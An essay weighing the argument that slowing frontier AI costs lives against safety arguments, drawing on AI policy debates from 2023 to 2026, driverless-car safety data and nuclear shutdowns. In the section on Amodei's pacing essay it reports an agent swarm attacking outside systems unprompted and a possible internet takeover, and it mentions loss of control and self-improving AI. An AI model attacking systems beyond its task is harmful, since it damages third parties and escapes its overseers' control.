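Marc Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from October 2023, goes much further than Ng did. Andreessen thinks medicine is in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together. He lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death that AI can fix, and calls it a form of murder when people die because the AI that would have saved them was prevented from existing. He doesn't estimate the number of deaths or name a bill or proposal, but his list of enemies includes "existential risk", "trust and safety" and the precautionary principle.

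His examples work better against caution in general than against anything safety advocates had asked for. Preventing car crashes and friendly fire mainly requires narrow AI, which the March letter did not seek to restrict. Pandemics are a better example, because a more capable general model might speed up vaccine design. But the same model might also help someone start a pandemic, which is one of the main reasons safety advocates give for slowing down.

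The manifesto's list of "patron saints" includes the online pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and a founder of effective accelerationism. Verdon and his collaborators based the movement on thermodynamics. In their account, life and intelligence grow by capturing more energy, and people ought to help this process. Their 2022 statement of principles disclaims any particular allegiance to biological life. Someone who holds that view has no special reason to give weight to patients' deaths, so the movement and the invisible graveyard argument support the same policy from incompatible premises.

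Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, replied that November in *My techno-optimism*. He agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology usually does great harm. But he makes an exception for AI because he thinks it could displace humans altogether, and he proposes speeding up defensive technologies, such as vaccines and secure software, ahead of dangerous ones. On this view, the invisible graveyard argument supports speeding up particular inventions but doesn't settle how fast to build AI.

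### California, Paris and the freeze on state laws

In 2024 the dispute turned to California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to write safety plans and made them liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI warned that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, and one concern in his veto message was that it could curtail innovation that serves the public good. Neither OpenAI nor Newsom estimated how much delay the bill would cause, and they included cures only implicitly, under innovation in general.

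The bill's sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, answered that it would require safety tests the largest developers had already promised to carry out. This is a good reply to a claim about delay, because a test that a company would run anyway causes no delay. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and two other professors called the bill the bare minimum for effective regulation.

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. His version of the argument was about harm to an industry. Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity to address the risks.

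In spring 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. Supporters of the freeze mostly warned of fifty conflicting sets of rules and of losing to China. Amodei objected in the *New York Times* that a ten-year freeze was far too blunt, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. In these two years, opponents of regulation constantly warned about lost innovation but seldom argued that people would die as a result.

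### Mandatory testing and the employees' letter

Amodei himself made the proposal that most resembles drug regulation, in June 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if badly designed. Amodei wants outside experts to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that would make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a model's release.

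He concedes to the critics that regulation can reduce a product's benefits directly and discourage innovation indirectly, and that regulators often lack the information to make the trade-off well. He therefore had mixed feelings about SB 1047, which he feared might impose pointless work while missing the real dangers. By 2026 he thought the risks had become definite enough for regulation to target.

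For medicines, he takes the critics' side. A drug candidate typically needs seven to eight years to get through the FDA or its European counterpart, and he expects AI to produce so many candidates that they "jam or overload" the system. He wants regulators to prepare to accept computer predictions in place of some animal tests, data-based comparison groups in place of some control patients, and new surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for survival. (Encainide's effect on heart rhythm was a surrogate endpoint too, and it misled doctors about whether patients would live.)

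Amodei's two positions are consistent if the harm from a bad drug is limited and the harm from a bad frontier model might not be. A reform that shortened the approval of new medicines by a year would also offset, for those medicines, a one-year delay in frontier AI. An opponent can correctly reply that patients would do better still with the reform and no delay, so the question is again how much risk the delay removes.

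Safety advocates mostly found the essay timid. In *AI #173*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz called it "soft-pedaling" and described the duties it would place on developers as "not ambitious".

In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter about the automation of AI research, and the number later passed 1,300. They feared that AI systems building better AI systems might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They wanted the US government to support international work on technical and political tools for slowing that research if necessary. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* stresses that the signatories were asking for preparation, not for a change in the pace of development now. Mowshowitz complained that many opponents' first response was to ignore this distinction.

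The difference between preparing to slow AI and actually slowing it matters a great deal to the graveyard argument. Preparation delays no cures until somebody acts on it, and the delay then depends on how much they slow AI and for how long. Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an analysis from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation, names new cures among the benefits that make slowing AI a serious step. It still recommends building the option to slow down, and choosing measures that would do little harm if the risks proved exaggerated. It also suggests that good preparation could let AI advance and spread faster than it does today.

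### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September 2026. He opens with the argument that AI could save lives, and makes it more personally than most of his opponents do. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He writes that not building AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

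Two developments had persuaded Amodei to ask for a slowdown all the same. Since roughly the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The damage was small, but Amodei thought that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the internet.

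What he wants to slow is the rate at which companies improve the capabilities of their models. Training would continue, and progress would "still seem fast". His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
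3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an agreement with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

None of these steps takes away a model that people already use, or touches a narrow system that reads mammograms.

He hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants the companies to spend that time on running their operations more reliably, alignment, understanding what happens inside their models, and testing. He believes this could "greatly reduce" the risk of something going seriously wrong, but doesn't estimate by how much. When he asks for the extra time, he also doesn't estimate how many lives could be lost by waiting.

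His own forecasts allow a rough estimate. If curing most major diseases would prevent half of the world's 62 million annual deaths, then with a pass-through of 1, a one-year slowdown would lead to 31 million additional deaths and a two-year slowdown to 62 million. Counting only people alive today, the slowdown would break even if it cut extinction risk by about 0.4 percentage points for one year, or 0.75 for two. Anyone who puts the risk at several per cent and believes that the extra time would "greatly reduce" it should therefore accept the slowdown. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand should reject it, because the expected number of lives saved by eliminating that risk would be smaller than the number lost to the delay.

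The true pass-through may well be lower, for a reason in Amodei's June essay. If AI produces more drug candidates than regulators can handle, some will wait in a queue whether they arrive in 2029 or 2030, so a delay in frontier AI would partly shorten the queue instead of postponing cures. This supports pacing only as long as drug regulators stay slow, and Amodei wants them to move faster.

### The executives and the president

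The heads of rival companies agreed with Amodei within days. The Indian Express reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators and saw no need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct and pointed to his own proposal for an industry standards body.

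Satya Nadella of Microsoft came closest to raising the harm caused by delay. He backed the independent auditors but said the industry also needed to "accelerate and spread the benefits of AI" across countries and companies. The two aims are compatible, since a company can put its existing models into more hospitals while taking longer over the next one. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta took a similar position. He argued that devoting most computing power to serving people, rather than to a race towards self-improving AI, was one of the surest paths to safety, and Meta pledged to do so.

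The opponents of a slowdown did not base their arguments on patients. David Sacks, an investor whom President Trump had made his adviser on AI, told the companies to stop pretending that their motives were purely altruistic. He said that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could agree not to build it, and that demanding their preferred regulations as a condition would "look like blackmail". At a conference in San Francisco, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, argued against slowing down and said "Run as fast as you can", according to the Guardian report relayed by Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Trump refused the slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

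The Indian Express quoted eight technology leaders on both sides of the dispute, and none of the quotations mentions a patient or a death. The people with the most influence over the pace of AI were arguing about control, motives and rivals. Most of those who brought up the sick were columnists.

### The column on harm to patients

One of the fullest versions of the argument appeared on Townhall, a conservative American site, soon after Amodei's essay. The columnist complains that people use "AI" for everything from software that flags a nodule on a lung scan to models that might help engineer a pathogen, and argues that holding back all medical AI because of the second kind "could cause real patient harm" through late diagnoses and missed insights.

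The column cites many figures, but none is an estimate of deaths from a slowdown. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI. Wider use of AI could save American health care $200–360 billion a year. In a single month, a quarter of hospitalised patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, suffered some harm from their care, and reviewers judged 43% of the harm preventable. The Medicare figure shows how much room for improvement there is, but estimating the effect of a slowdown would also require knowing how many of those injuries AI would prevent, and how many of these it would fail to prevent if frontier development slowed. The savings estimate was made in 2023 for technology that existed then, so a pause on every new model wouldn't have delayed the savings, though a ban on medical AI would have.

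The columnist is arguing against roughly a ban on medical AI, which Amodei hadn't proposed. Three months earlier, he had asked regulators to prepare to approve AI-assisted medicines faster. The column contains material for a stronger objection. OpenAI had just described researchers using a general-purpose frontier model to look for antibiotics, and Anthropic was setting up biology laboratories. If frontier models are becoming tools of drug discovery, slowing their improvement could slow discovery, and the distinction between narrow and frontier AI protects patients less than it seems to. To show that a slowdown would lead to deaths, the columnist would have to show that the next model finds drugs the present one can't. That is plausible, but the column doesn't try to show it.

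The columnist also suggests that talk of catastrophe might frighten patients, doctors and investors away from useful tools, whatever the law says. A campaign for pacing would then do harm that no exemption for medicine could prevent. The only evidence in the column is an American Medical Association survey that points the other way. It found that 76% of doctors saw advantages in AI for patient care, up from 65% a few years earlier. But the survey dates from March, before the summer's alarms, so it can't show how doctors reacted to them.

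Safety advocates answer this kind of column by pointing to the AI models that already exist. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that if companies stopped building more powerful models tomorrow, everyone could keep using today's, which "could still transform science, medicine, and the economy". If that is right, much of the benefit is already available and patients are waiting for hospitals to adopt it, though the further benefit from more powerful models could still be large.

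The Progressive's *The AI Race is Putting Patients at Risk* (2026) reverses the argument by including patients among those harmed by rapid AI development. In 2024, criminals hacked Change Healthcare, a billing company, disrupting payments and care across the United States and affecting about 193 million people. AI could make such attacks easier. A 2026 study found that a language model underestimated the urgency of 52% of medical emergencies in a structured test. The writer wants a federal framework for AI in health care, which would cover the same products that the Townhall columnist wants to free from regulation. The two sides usually discuss different policies, but here they disagree about the same one, which is not the policy discussed in Amodei's essay.

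### Later uses, October to December 2026

PJ Media's *Tech Leaders and Economists Push Back Against AI Alarmism* (2026) is by a columnist who had reluctantly concluded that a slowdown, or even a pause, might be necessary, but who worries about the regulation that could follow. He expects Congress to "strangle AI in the crib" and federal agencies to spend years writing rules. The benefits he says would be lost are cheaper goods, quicker building permits and a personal tutor for every child. He puts no figure on these economic losses, and estimating deaths from them would also require linking income to health.

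Others fear the same overregulation and conclude that the industry should slow down now. In a September 2026 Straits Times column, *Going faster will only slow AI down*, John Thornhill warns that without stronger safeguards, any disaster could set off a furious public backlash and an excessive response from regulators. Rao (2026) puts the argument as a slogan in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". The FDA's much slower reviews after the thalidomide scandal give this argument some support. If one bad accident can produce decades of delay, a year of caution that prevents the accident could bring cures sooner. Critics of regulation use the same history to warn against taking the first step toward it. Whether they are right depends on whether a modest law or a disaster is more likely to lead to a strict law.

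The November Townhall columnist approves of the accord that the White House had already persuaded leading developers to sign, which includes embedded evaluators, although the column's title sounds like a rejection of pacing. The columnist asks which diseases AI has cured in the two years since Amodei promised great things, and wants the White House to direct the industry toward cancer. The columnist also proposes that every frontier developer devote at least 75% of its computing power to serving users and "stop racing toward recursive self-improvement". By one estimate, the share that goes to users is now below 40%.

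That would severely slow the development of new models. The share of computing power left for building them would fall from over 60% to at most 25%, so a developer would need about 2.4 times its present computing power to keep its research going at the current rate. The column is the clearest example of the promise of cures being used to argue for slowing the frontier. It assumes that more computing power for today's systems would help cancer patients more than better systems would, while opponents of pacing hold the opposite view.

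In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his three reasons is that AI has great benefits. The others are that authoritarian states must not get there first and that he thinks safe AI is possible. He instead suggests a much milder measure, legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. As a first step, Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on better models.

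In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) could hardly find words for how inadequate he thought the 14-day wait was. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate us from dangerous capabilities, so the waits would add up to 84 days. Even if AI would prevent half of all deaths and that benefit arrived a full 84 days later, about 7 million more people would die, and a cut of less than 0.1 percentage points in extinction risk would make up for it. The real delay would be much shorter, because Anthropic's researchers could carry on with their older models and its competitors wouldn't have to wait at all. Such a short delay gives the graveyard argument very little force, but it may also do very little to reduce the risk.

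Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The invisible graveyard argument does apply to a slowdown that long. On the assumptions used for Amodei's year or two, a ten-year delay would lead to 310 million deaths, and would have to cut extinction risk by about 3.7 percentage points to make up for those deaths. Lifland doubts that a year or two would be enough to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence, so he thinks the short delay may achieve too little. In thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds it frustrating that Amodei keeps opening with AI's great potential and asserts, without arguing for it, that all will turn out well if everyone does their job.

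### China, market power and liberty

Most opposition to slowing frontier AI development rests on arguments other than delayed cures, so it would remain even if someone proved that a slowdown would delay none.

Trump would still want to beat China. This argument is about which country holds the power that advanced AI confers, and Amodei accepts much of it, since he opposes any slowdown that would let China overtake the United States. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the one about lives. If Chinese developers continued at full speed while Americans slowed down, Chinese models might find the cures instead, and fewer patients would die because of the American delay. The slowdown would also reduce extinction risk less, for the same reason. Someone who says both that China will build advanced AI anyway and that a pause would kill millions has to explain why Chinese discoveries wouldn't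 reach those people.

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, would still object to a few dominant firms setting the rules for everyone. He called them "a cartel by any other name". Huang has accused Amodei of wanting to control the entire industry, which Amodei has called an outrageous lie. These complaints are about who decides the pace of AI development, and they would apply equally if the cartel decided to speed up. They concern lives lost only if a cartel would also make medical AI more expensive or scarcer, which neither Gomez nor Huang claims in the remarks quoted.

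The first Townhall columnist would still say that people "should be free to choose AI tools" for advice and second opinions. This claim about liberty applies even to a tool that saves no lives. It does not extend to building a dangerous model, because the builder imposes the risk on others, whereas a patient who chooses a chatbot takes the risk himself.

### Numbers and targets

From Ng's tweet to the columns of November 2026, these opponents did not estimate how many deaths the policies they attacked would cause. They cited sums of money, counts of devices, rates of medical error and shares of computing power. The explicit death counts come from people trying to work out whether a delay would be worth it, such as the writer on LessWrong who weighed 600 million deaths against 400 million, and Bostrom in his 2026 paper. Campaigners may have good reason to leave the number out, because a reader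 who sees that a delay would cause 31 million deaths is likely to ask how many it might prevent. With a world population of 8.3 billion, even a small cut in extinction risk would prevent a large number of deaths in expectation.

People who use the argument also often attack something other than what was proposed. Ng addressed, at least in part, the pause that the letter asked for. But Andreessen attacked "any deceleration", the first Townhall columnist attacked restraints on medical AI that Amodei hadn't suggested, and some opponents of the July letter treated a request for tools as a demand to slow down. The outline of a September episode of ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* includes a discussion of what "an eighteen-month pause costs in cancer cures", although Amodei had written that same week that pacing does not mean halting.

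Opponents can fairly answer that a policy's advocates don't control how it later changes, and that "pacing" in September could become a pause by the following year. By December, Lifland was indeed asking for a pause. But the harm an eighteen-month halt would cause is little evidence against outside evaluators or a two-week wait.

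## Deaths attributed to caution over driverless cars and nuclear power

Opponents of AI regulation have rarely counted the deaths they say it would cause. Researchers have counted such deaths for two technologies that frighten people, driverless cars and nuclear power. Driverless cars use narrow AI, so their record is direct evidence of how at least one kind of AI affects safety.

### RAND's estimate for driverless cars

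In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared rules for when the public may buy driverless cars. A permissive rule allows sales once the cars are 10% safer than the average human driver. Stricter rules delay sales until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. They compared the rules across 500 possible futures, varying how fast the cars improve, how quickly people switch to them, how much people drive and how safe ordinary cars become.

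RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, and account for 80% of American driving after 40 years. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, reaching 80% in 30 years, but the cars save only 580,000 lives by 2070. The 20-year delay therefore results in 520,000 more deaths, or 26,000 for each year of delay.

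The permissive rule saved more lives than waiting in most scenarios over the short term, and waiting did not save more lives in any scenario over the long term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) puts the difference at thousands of deaths over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

Very little of this gain comes from the first cars sold. Even if cars 10% safer had replaced every vehicle in America in 2016, they would have prevented only about 3,700 of that year's 37,000 road deaths. In the model, early release saves more lives because the cars improve as they are driven more, so selling them sooner makes very safe cars common earlier. Kalra and Groves accepted that waiting might cause few additional deaths if the cars could improve rapidly without widespread use, but they thought that implausible.

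Waymo, a robotaxi company that began as Google's driverless car project, had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over its first 7.1 million miles without anyone at the wheel, according to a comparison cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo reached this level of safety before its cars were widely used, through years of simulation and testing with safety drivers. If its cars prevent deaths as well as they prevent injuries, Waymo met RAND's 75% standard almost from the start, and a law imposing that standard would have delayed it very little.

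RAND's first future also had the public buying driverless cars in 2020, when no company had one to sell. A rule can't delay a product that isn't ready. (Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle start-up, when the report came out. RAND discloses this and says that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.)

### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of about 58), and 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

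Waymo compares its cars with everyone who drives a passenger vehicle in the same areas and on the same kinds of road, excluding freeways. It takes the human crashes from police records and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the estimated 32% that drivers fail to report. It makes no such adjustment for serious crashes, which if anything makes human drivers look safer than they are.

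Waymo did this analysis itself. Its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, most recently with data from 56.7 million miles, and anyone can download the figures. Insurance claims provide a partial check. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined 25.3 million miles and found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than among drivers in general. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the reduction was still 90% compared with drivers of recent models with modern safety features, so the age of other people's cars explains little of the gap.

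Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, remains unconvinced, and argues that cities have many better ways to prevent fatal crashes even if robotaxis prove safer. Waymo's comparison includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it can't show that a Waymo is safer than a careful, sober person. None of the five areas gets much snow, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day. But these gaps would have to be very large to account for a difference of 3 against 58. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* also points in Waymo's favour. It reviewed reports of 78 crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

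Driverless cars with a good average safety record can still have a specific fault. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan, who wrongly replied that the bus's signals were off. The car then drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Nobody was hurt. Waymo had recalled its software in 2025 because of similar incidents. *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that federal regulators opened an inquiry in November into whether the recall had worked.

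Waymo calculated that its fleet, then driving over 4 million miles a week, was preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days. At that rate, a six-month halt would lead to about 23 more such crashes if human drivers covered the same miles. The number is small because the fleet is small, and a halt that also stopped the fleet from growing would lead to more crashes.

### Why nobody can yet compare deaths

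Road deaths are too rare per mile for a fleet the size of Waymo's to show whether driverless cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate at 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At that rate, human drivers would have had three or four deaths over Waymo's entire mileage.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as people:

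n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

Here n is the number of miles, C is the confidence level and R is the chance of driving one mile without a death. With a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and 95% confidence, n is 275 million. Waymo has driven almost that far, but in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and one person died. Waymo was not to blame, but the human rate includes crashes regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. With one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

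Measuring the death rate of driverless cars to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or more than forty years at 4 million miles a week. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths alone, so it combines them with serious injuries. The national death rate is also an imperfect benchmark, because it includes freeways and country roads.

RAND's permissive rule would be hard to apply because small improvements in safety are hard to prove. It would take about 22 billion miles of driving to show that a car causes 10% fewer deaths than human drivers, by the method in *Driving to Safety*. No developer could do that before selling the car, so a regulator would have to rely on injuries, simulations and judgement. A car that is 90% safer is much easier to recognise, since it would probably drive 275 million miles without causing a death. RAND's count of lives leaves out this advantage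 of a stricter standard.

### Japan after Fukushima

In March 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and three of its reactors melted down. Within 14 months, Japan had shut all its reactors. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Shutdown of nuclear after Fukushima caused more deaths than the accident itself* (2019).

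*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) used these increases to estimate how many people died because electricity became more expensive. Prices rose most where utilities had relied most on nuclear power, so the economists could compare regions. They found that people facing higher prices used less electricity, and that more of them died in very cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities, home to 28% of the population. The same rate nationwide would mean about 4,600 deaths.

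They compared this with the accident's death toll. The Cato Institute's *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a summary of the study, gives 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. The comparison made headlines, but most of the deaths it attributed to the accident came from the evacuation, which was itself a precaution. Fukushima's official count of deaths linked to the evacuation and its aftermath has since passed 2,300, which exceeds the 21-city estimate but not the national one. The journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), keeps the finding about cold weather but leaves the comparison out of its abstract.

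The shutdown could only prevent future accidents, so the deaths it caused should be compared with the deaths expected from those accidents, not with Fukushima's toll. If the shutdown caused about 1,100 deaths a year nationwide, it would have saved lives overall only by preventing an accident as deadly as Fukushima roughly every fourteen months, or every two years using the later evacuation count. No plausible estimate of the danger is that high. The study is therefore strong evidence against keeping the whole fleet shut, though it doesn't show that Japan should have restarted every reactor without checking it. Japan could also have prevented some of the deaths by helping people pay for heating.

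The estimate leaves out other effects of the shutdown. Extra pollution from fossil fuels presumably killed people too. Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka later found that official campaigns to save electricity raised deaths on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning.

### Germany's phase-out

Germany shut 8 of its 17 reactors in 2011, soon after Fukushima, and closed the last three in 2023. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated the effects of the early closures in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from power plants to predict how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, then estimated how much extra air pollution this caused and how many people it killed.

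Their 2019 working paper estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 deaths and cost $12 billion a year, with those deaths making up over 70% of the cost. The version published in 2022 estimated a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion, still mostly from air pollution. Both versions concluded that the phase-out cost more than it saved by reducing accident risk and waste. United Nations agencies have projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the people most exposed to radiation from Chernobyl. To offset 1,100 deaths a year, closing the reactors would have had to prevent a disaster of that size about every three and a half years.

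Nobody can identify the people who died. The death toll is an estimate, made by multiplying small increases in pollution by the risk of death that earlier research linked to them. Much of the range in the estimated cost comes from disagreement about that risk and about how to value a death. Defenders of the phase-out say it also helped build political support for wind and solar power, an effect that a model of existing power plants can't capture. But Germany could have built the same wind farms and closed its coal plants before its nuclear ones.

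### Whether accidents cause longer delays than precautions

Safety advocates can accept these estimates and argue that they support precaution. Both shutdowns followed an accident, so a precaution that had prevented the accident would have kept the reactors running. John Thornhill makes a similar case about AI in a column for The Straits Times, and Kalra made it about cars. In RAND's article, she warned that a backlash against one crash "could grind the industry to a halt", and favoured a standard between slightly better than human and nearly perfect.

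The reply depends on how much a precaution lowers the chance of a shutdown, as well as on the length of the two delays. A precaution that causes a one-year delay saves time on average only if it lowers the chance of a ten-year shutdown by more than ten percentage points.

Fukushima is the best example of why safety rules should bind the whole industry, since one operator's carelessness can delay a careful one by more than a decade. In 2008, the plant's owner calculated that a tsunami there could reach more than 15 metres, far above the defences, but didn't strengthen them. Protecting the backup generators would have taken a few years at one plant. After the accident, no Japanese reactor operated for nearly two years from September 2013, and only 14 of the original 54 had restarted by the end of 2024. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake but survived the tsunami because it stood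 on higher ground, yet it stayed shut until 2024.

Chernobyl gives the reply more mixed support. Soviet engineers noticed in 1983 that inserting the control rods in Chernobyl's type of reactor could briefly increase its power, a fault that contributed to the explosion in 1986. After the explosion, they corrected the fault in the remaining reactors, some of which are still running. Italy, which had no reactors of that type, voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed its last plants in 1990. Alexey Makarin, Nancy Qian and Shaoda Wang estimate that the worldwide slowdown in building reactors after Chernobyl led to the loss of hundreds of millions of life years, mainly through air pollution.

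But France went on completing reactors into the late 1990s. American utilities had stopped ordering them before either Chernobyl or the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected, and costs were rising, partly because of stricter safety rules. Precaution therefore contributed to the American slowdown even before these accidents.

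An accident involving Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, shows how much the response to a crash depends on the developer's conduct. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had withheld information about the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide and later admitted to filing a false report with federal regulators. General Motors stopped funding Cruise in December 2024.

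The delay was permanent for Cruise, but the industry carried on. Waymo's total grew from 7.1 million miles at the end of that October to 271.3 million by June 2026. Regulators punished the company that had misled them and let its competitor expand. This suggests that one bad accident needn't stop a whole technology, and that honest reporting, one of the cheapest safety requirements, can prevent some of the delay.

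Critics of precaution reply that public overreaction is exactly what they are complaining about. After Fukushima, Germany chose to close reactors that no tsunami could reach. If voters respond to accidents by demanding shutdowns that kill more people, critics want politicians to resist them, and they see no reason to accept extra delays beforehand to keep the public calm. This is good advice for a government responding to an accident, but it is less useful to one deciding beforehand whether to require a sea wall, because that government can't count on its successors to stay calm. It should include the likely overreaction in its estimate of an accident's harm, provided that the sea wall really would prevent the accident.

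### How frontier AI differs

As with nuclear power, an accident by one frontier AI developer could lead governments to restrict all developers. An accident much worse than the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents might lead to AI shutdowns, as Fukushima led to the shutdown of Japanese reactors. This risk gives developers who want to move fast a reason to support rules for their competitors.

The benefits of general-purpose AI are much harder to measure than those of driverless cars or nuclear power. A robotaxi does the same job as human drivers on the same streets, so its crash rate can be compared with theirs. A reactor replaces coal, whose effects on health are well studied. No similar comparison exists for the cures that a future general-purpose model might find, so estimates of the harm from delaying that model depend on forecasts.

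As with drugs, the harm that cars and reactors can do is limited, whereas frontier AI might cause human extinction. RAND's result depends on the cars being safer than human drivers from the first day of sale and improving through mistakes that kill a few people at a time. With frontier AI, the dispute is over whether having a model would be safer than going without it. The reply about accidents and delay applies only to smaller AI disasters that could set off decades of restriction, because extinction would leave no public to overreact.

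## What AI has delivered in medicine, and what a delay would postpone

People who quantify the harm from a pause multiply the world's deaths per day by the share they guess AI will prevent and by the length of the delay. Researchers can base that share on crash records for driverless cars, but they have to rely on forecasts for future medical AI.

### Amodei's forecast

The best-known forecast is in Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that "powerful AI" would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into the 5 to 10 years after it arrives. He defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks and to run as millions of copies at once.

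Amodei reasons that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of progress in biology. These discoveries seem to depend more on insight than on money. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei thinks powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. He doubts it could make them a hundred times as fast, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

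He expects this to end nearly all natural infectious disease, prevent Alzheimer's, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more and double the human lifespan to 150. He admits that he used no "rigorous methodology" to draw up the list. Cancer kills a little under 10 million people a year, so a 95% cut would by itself prevent about 15% of all deaths, and delaying it by six months would lead to about 4.6 million more deaths.

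Amodei hasn't changed his predicted dates. In 2024 he imagined the whole list coming true in 7 to 12 years if powerful AI arrived soon, or between 2031 and 2036. In September 2026 he expected cures for most major diseases in five to ten years, which is the same period. But in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he looked back on the earlier essay and turned to the dangers that people would have to survive first.

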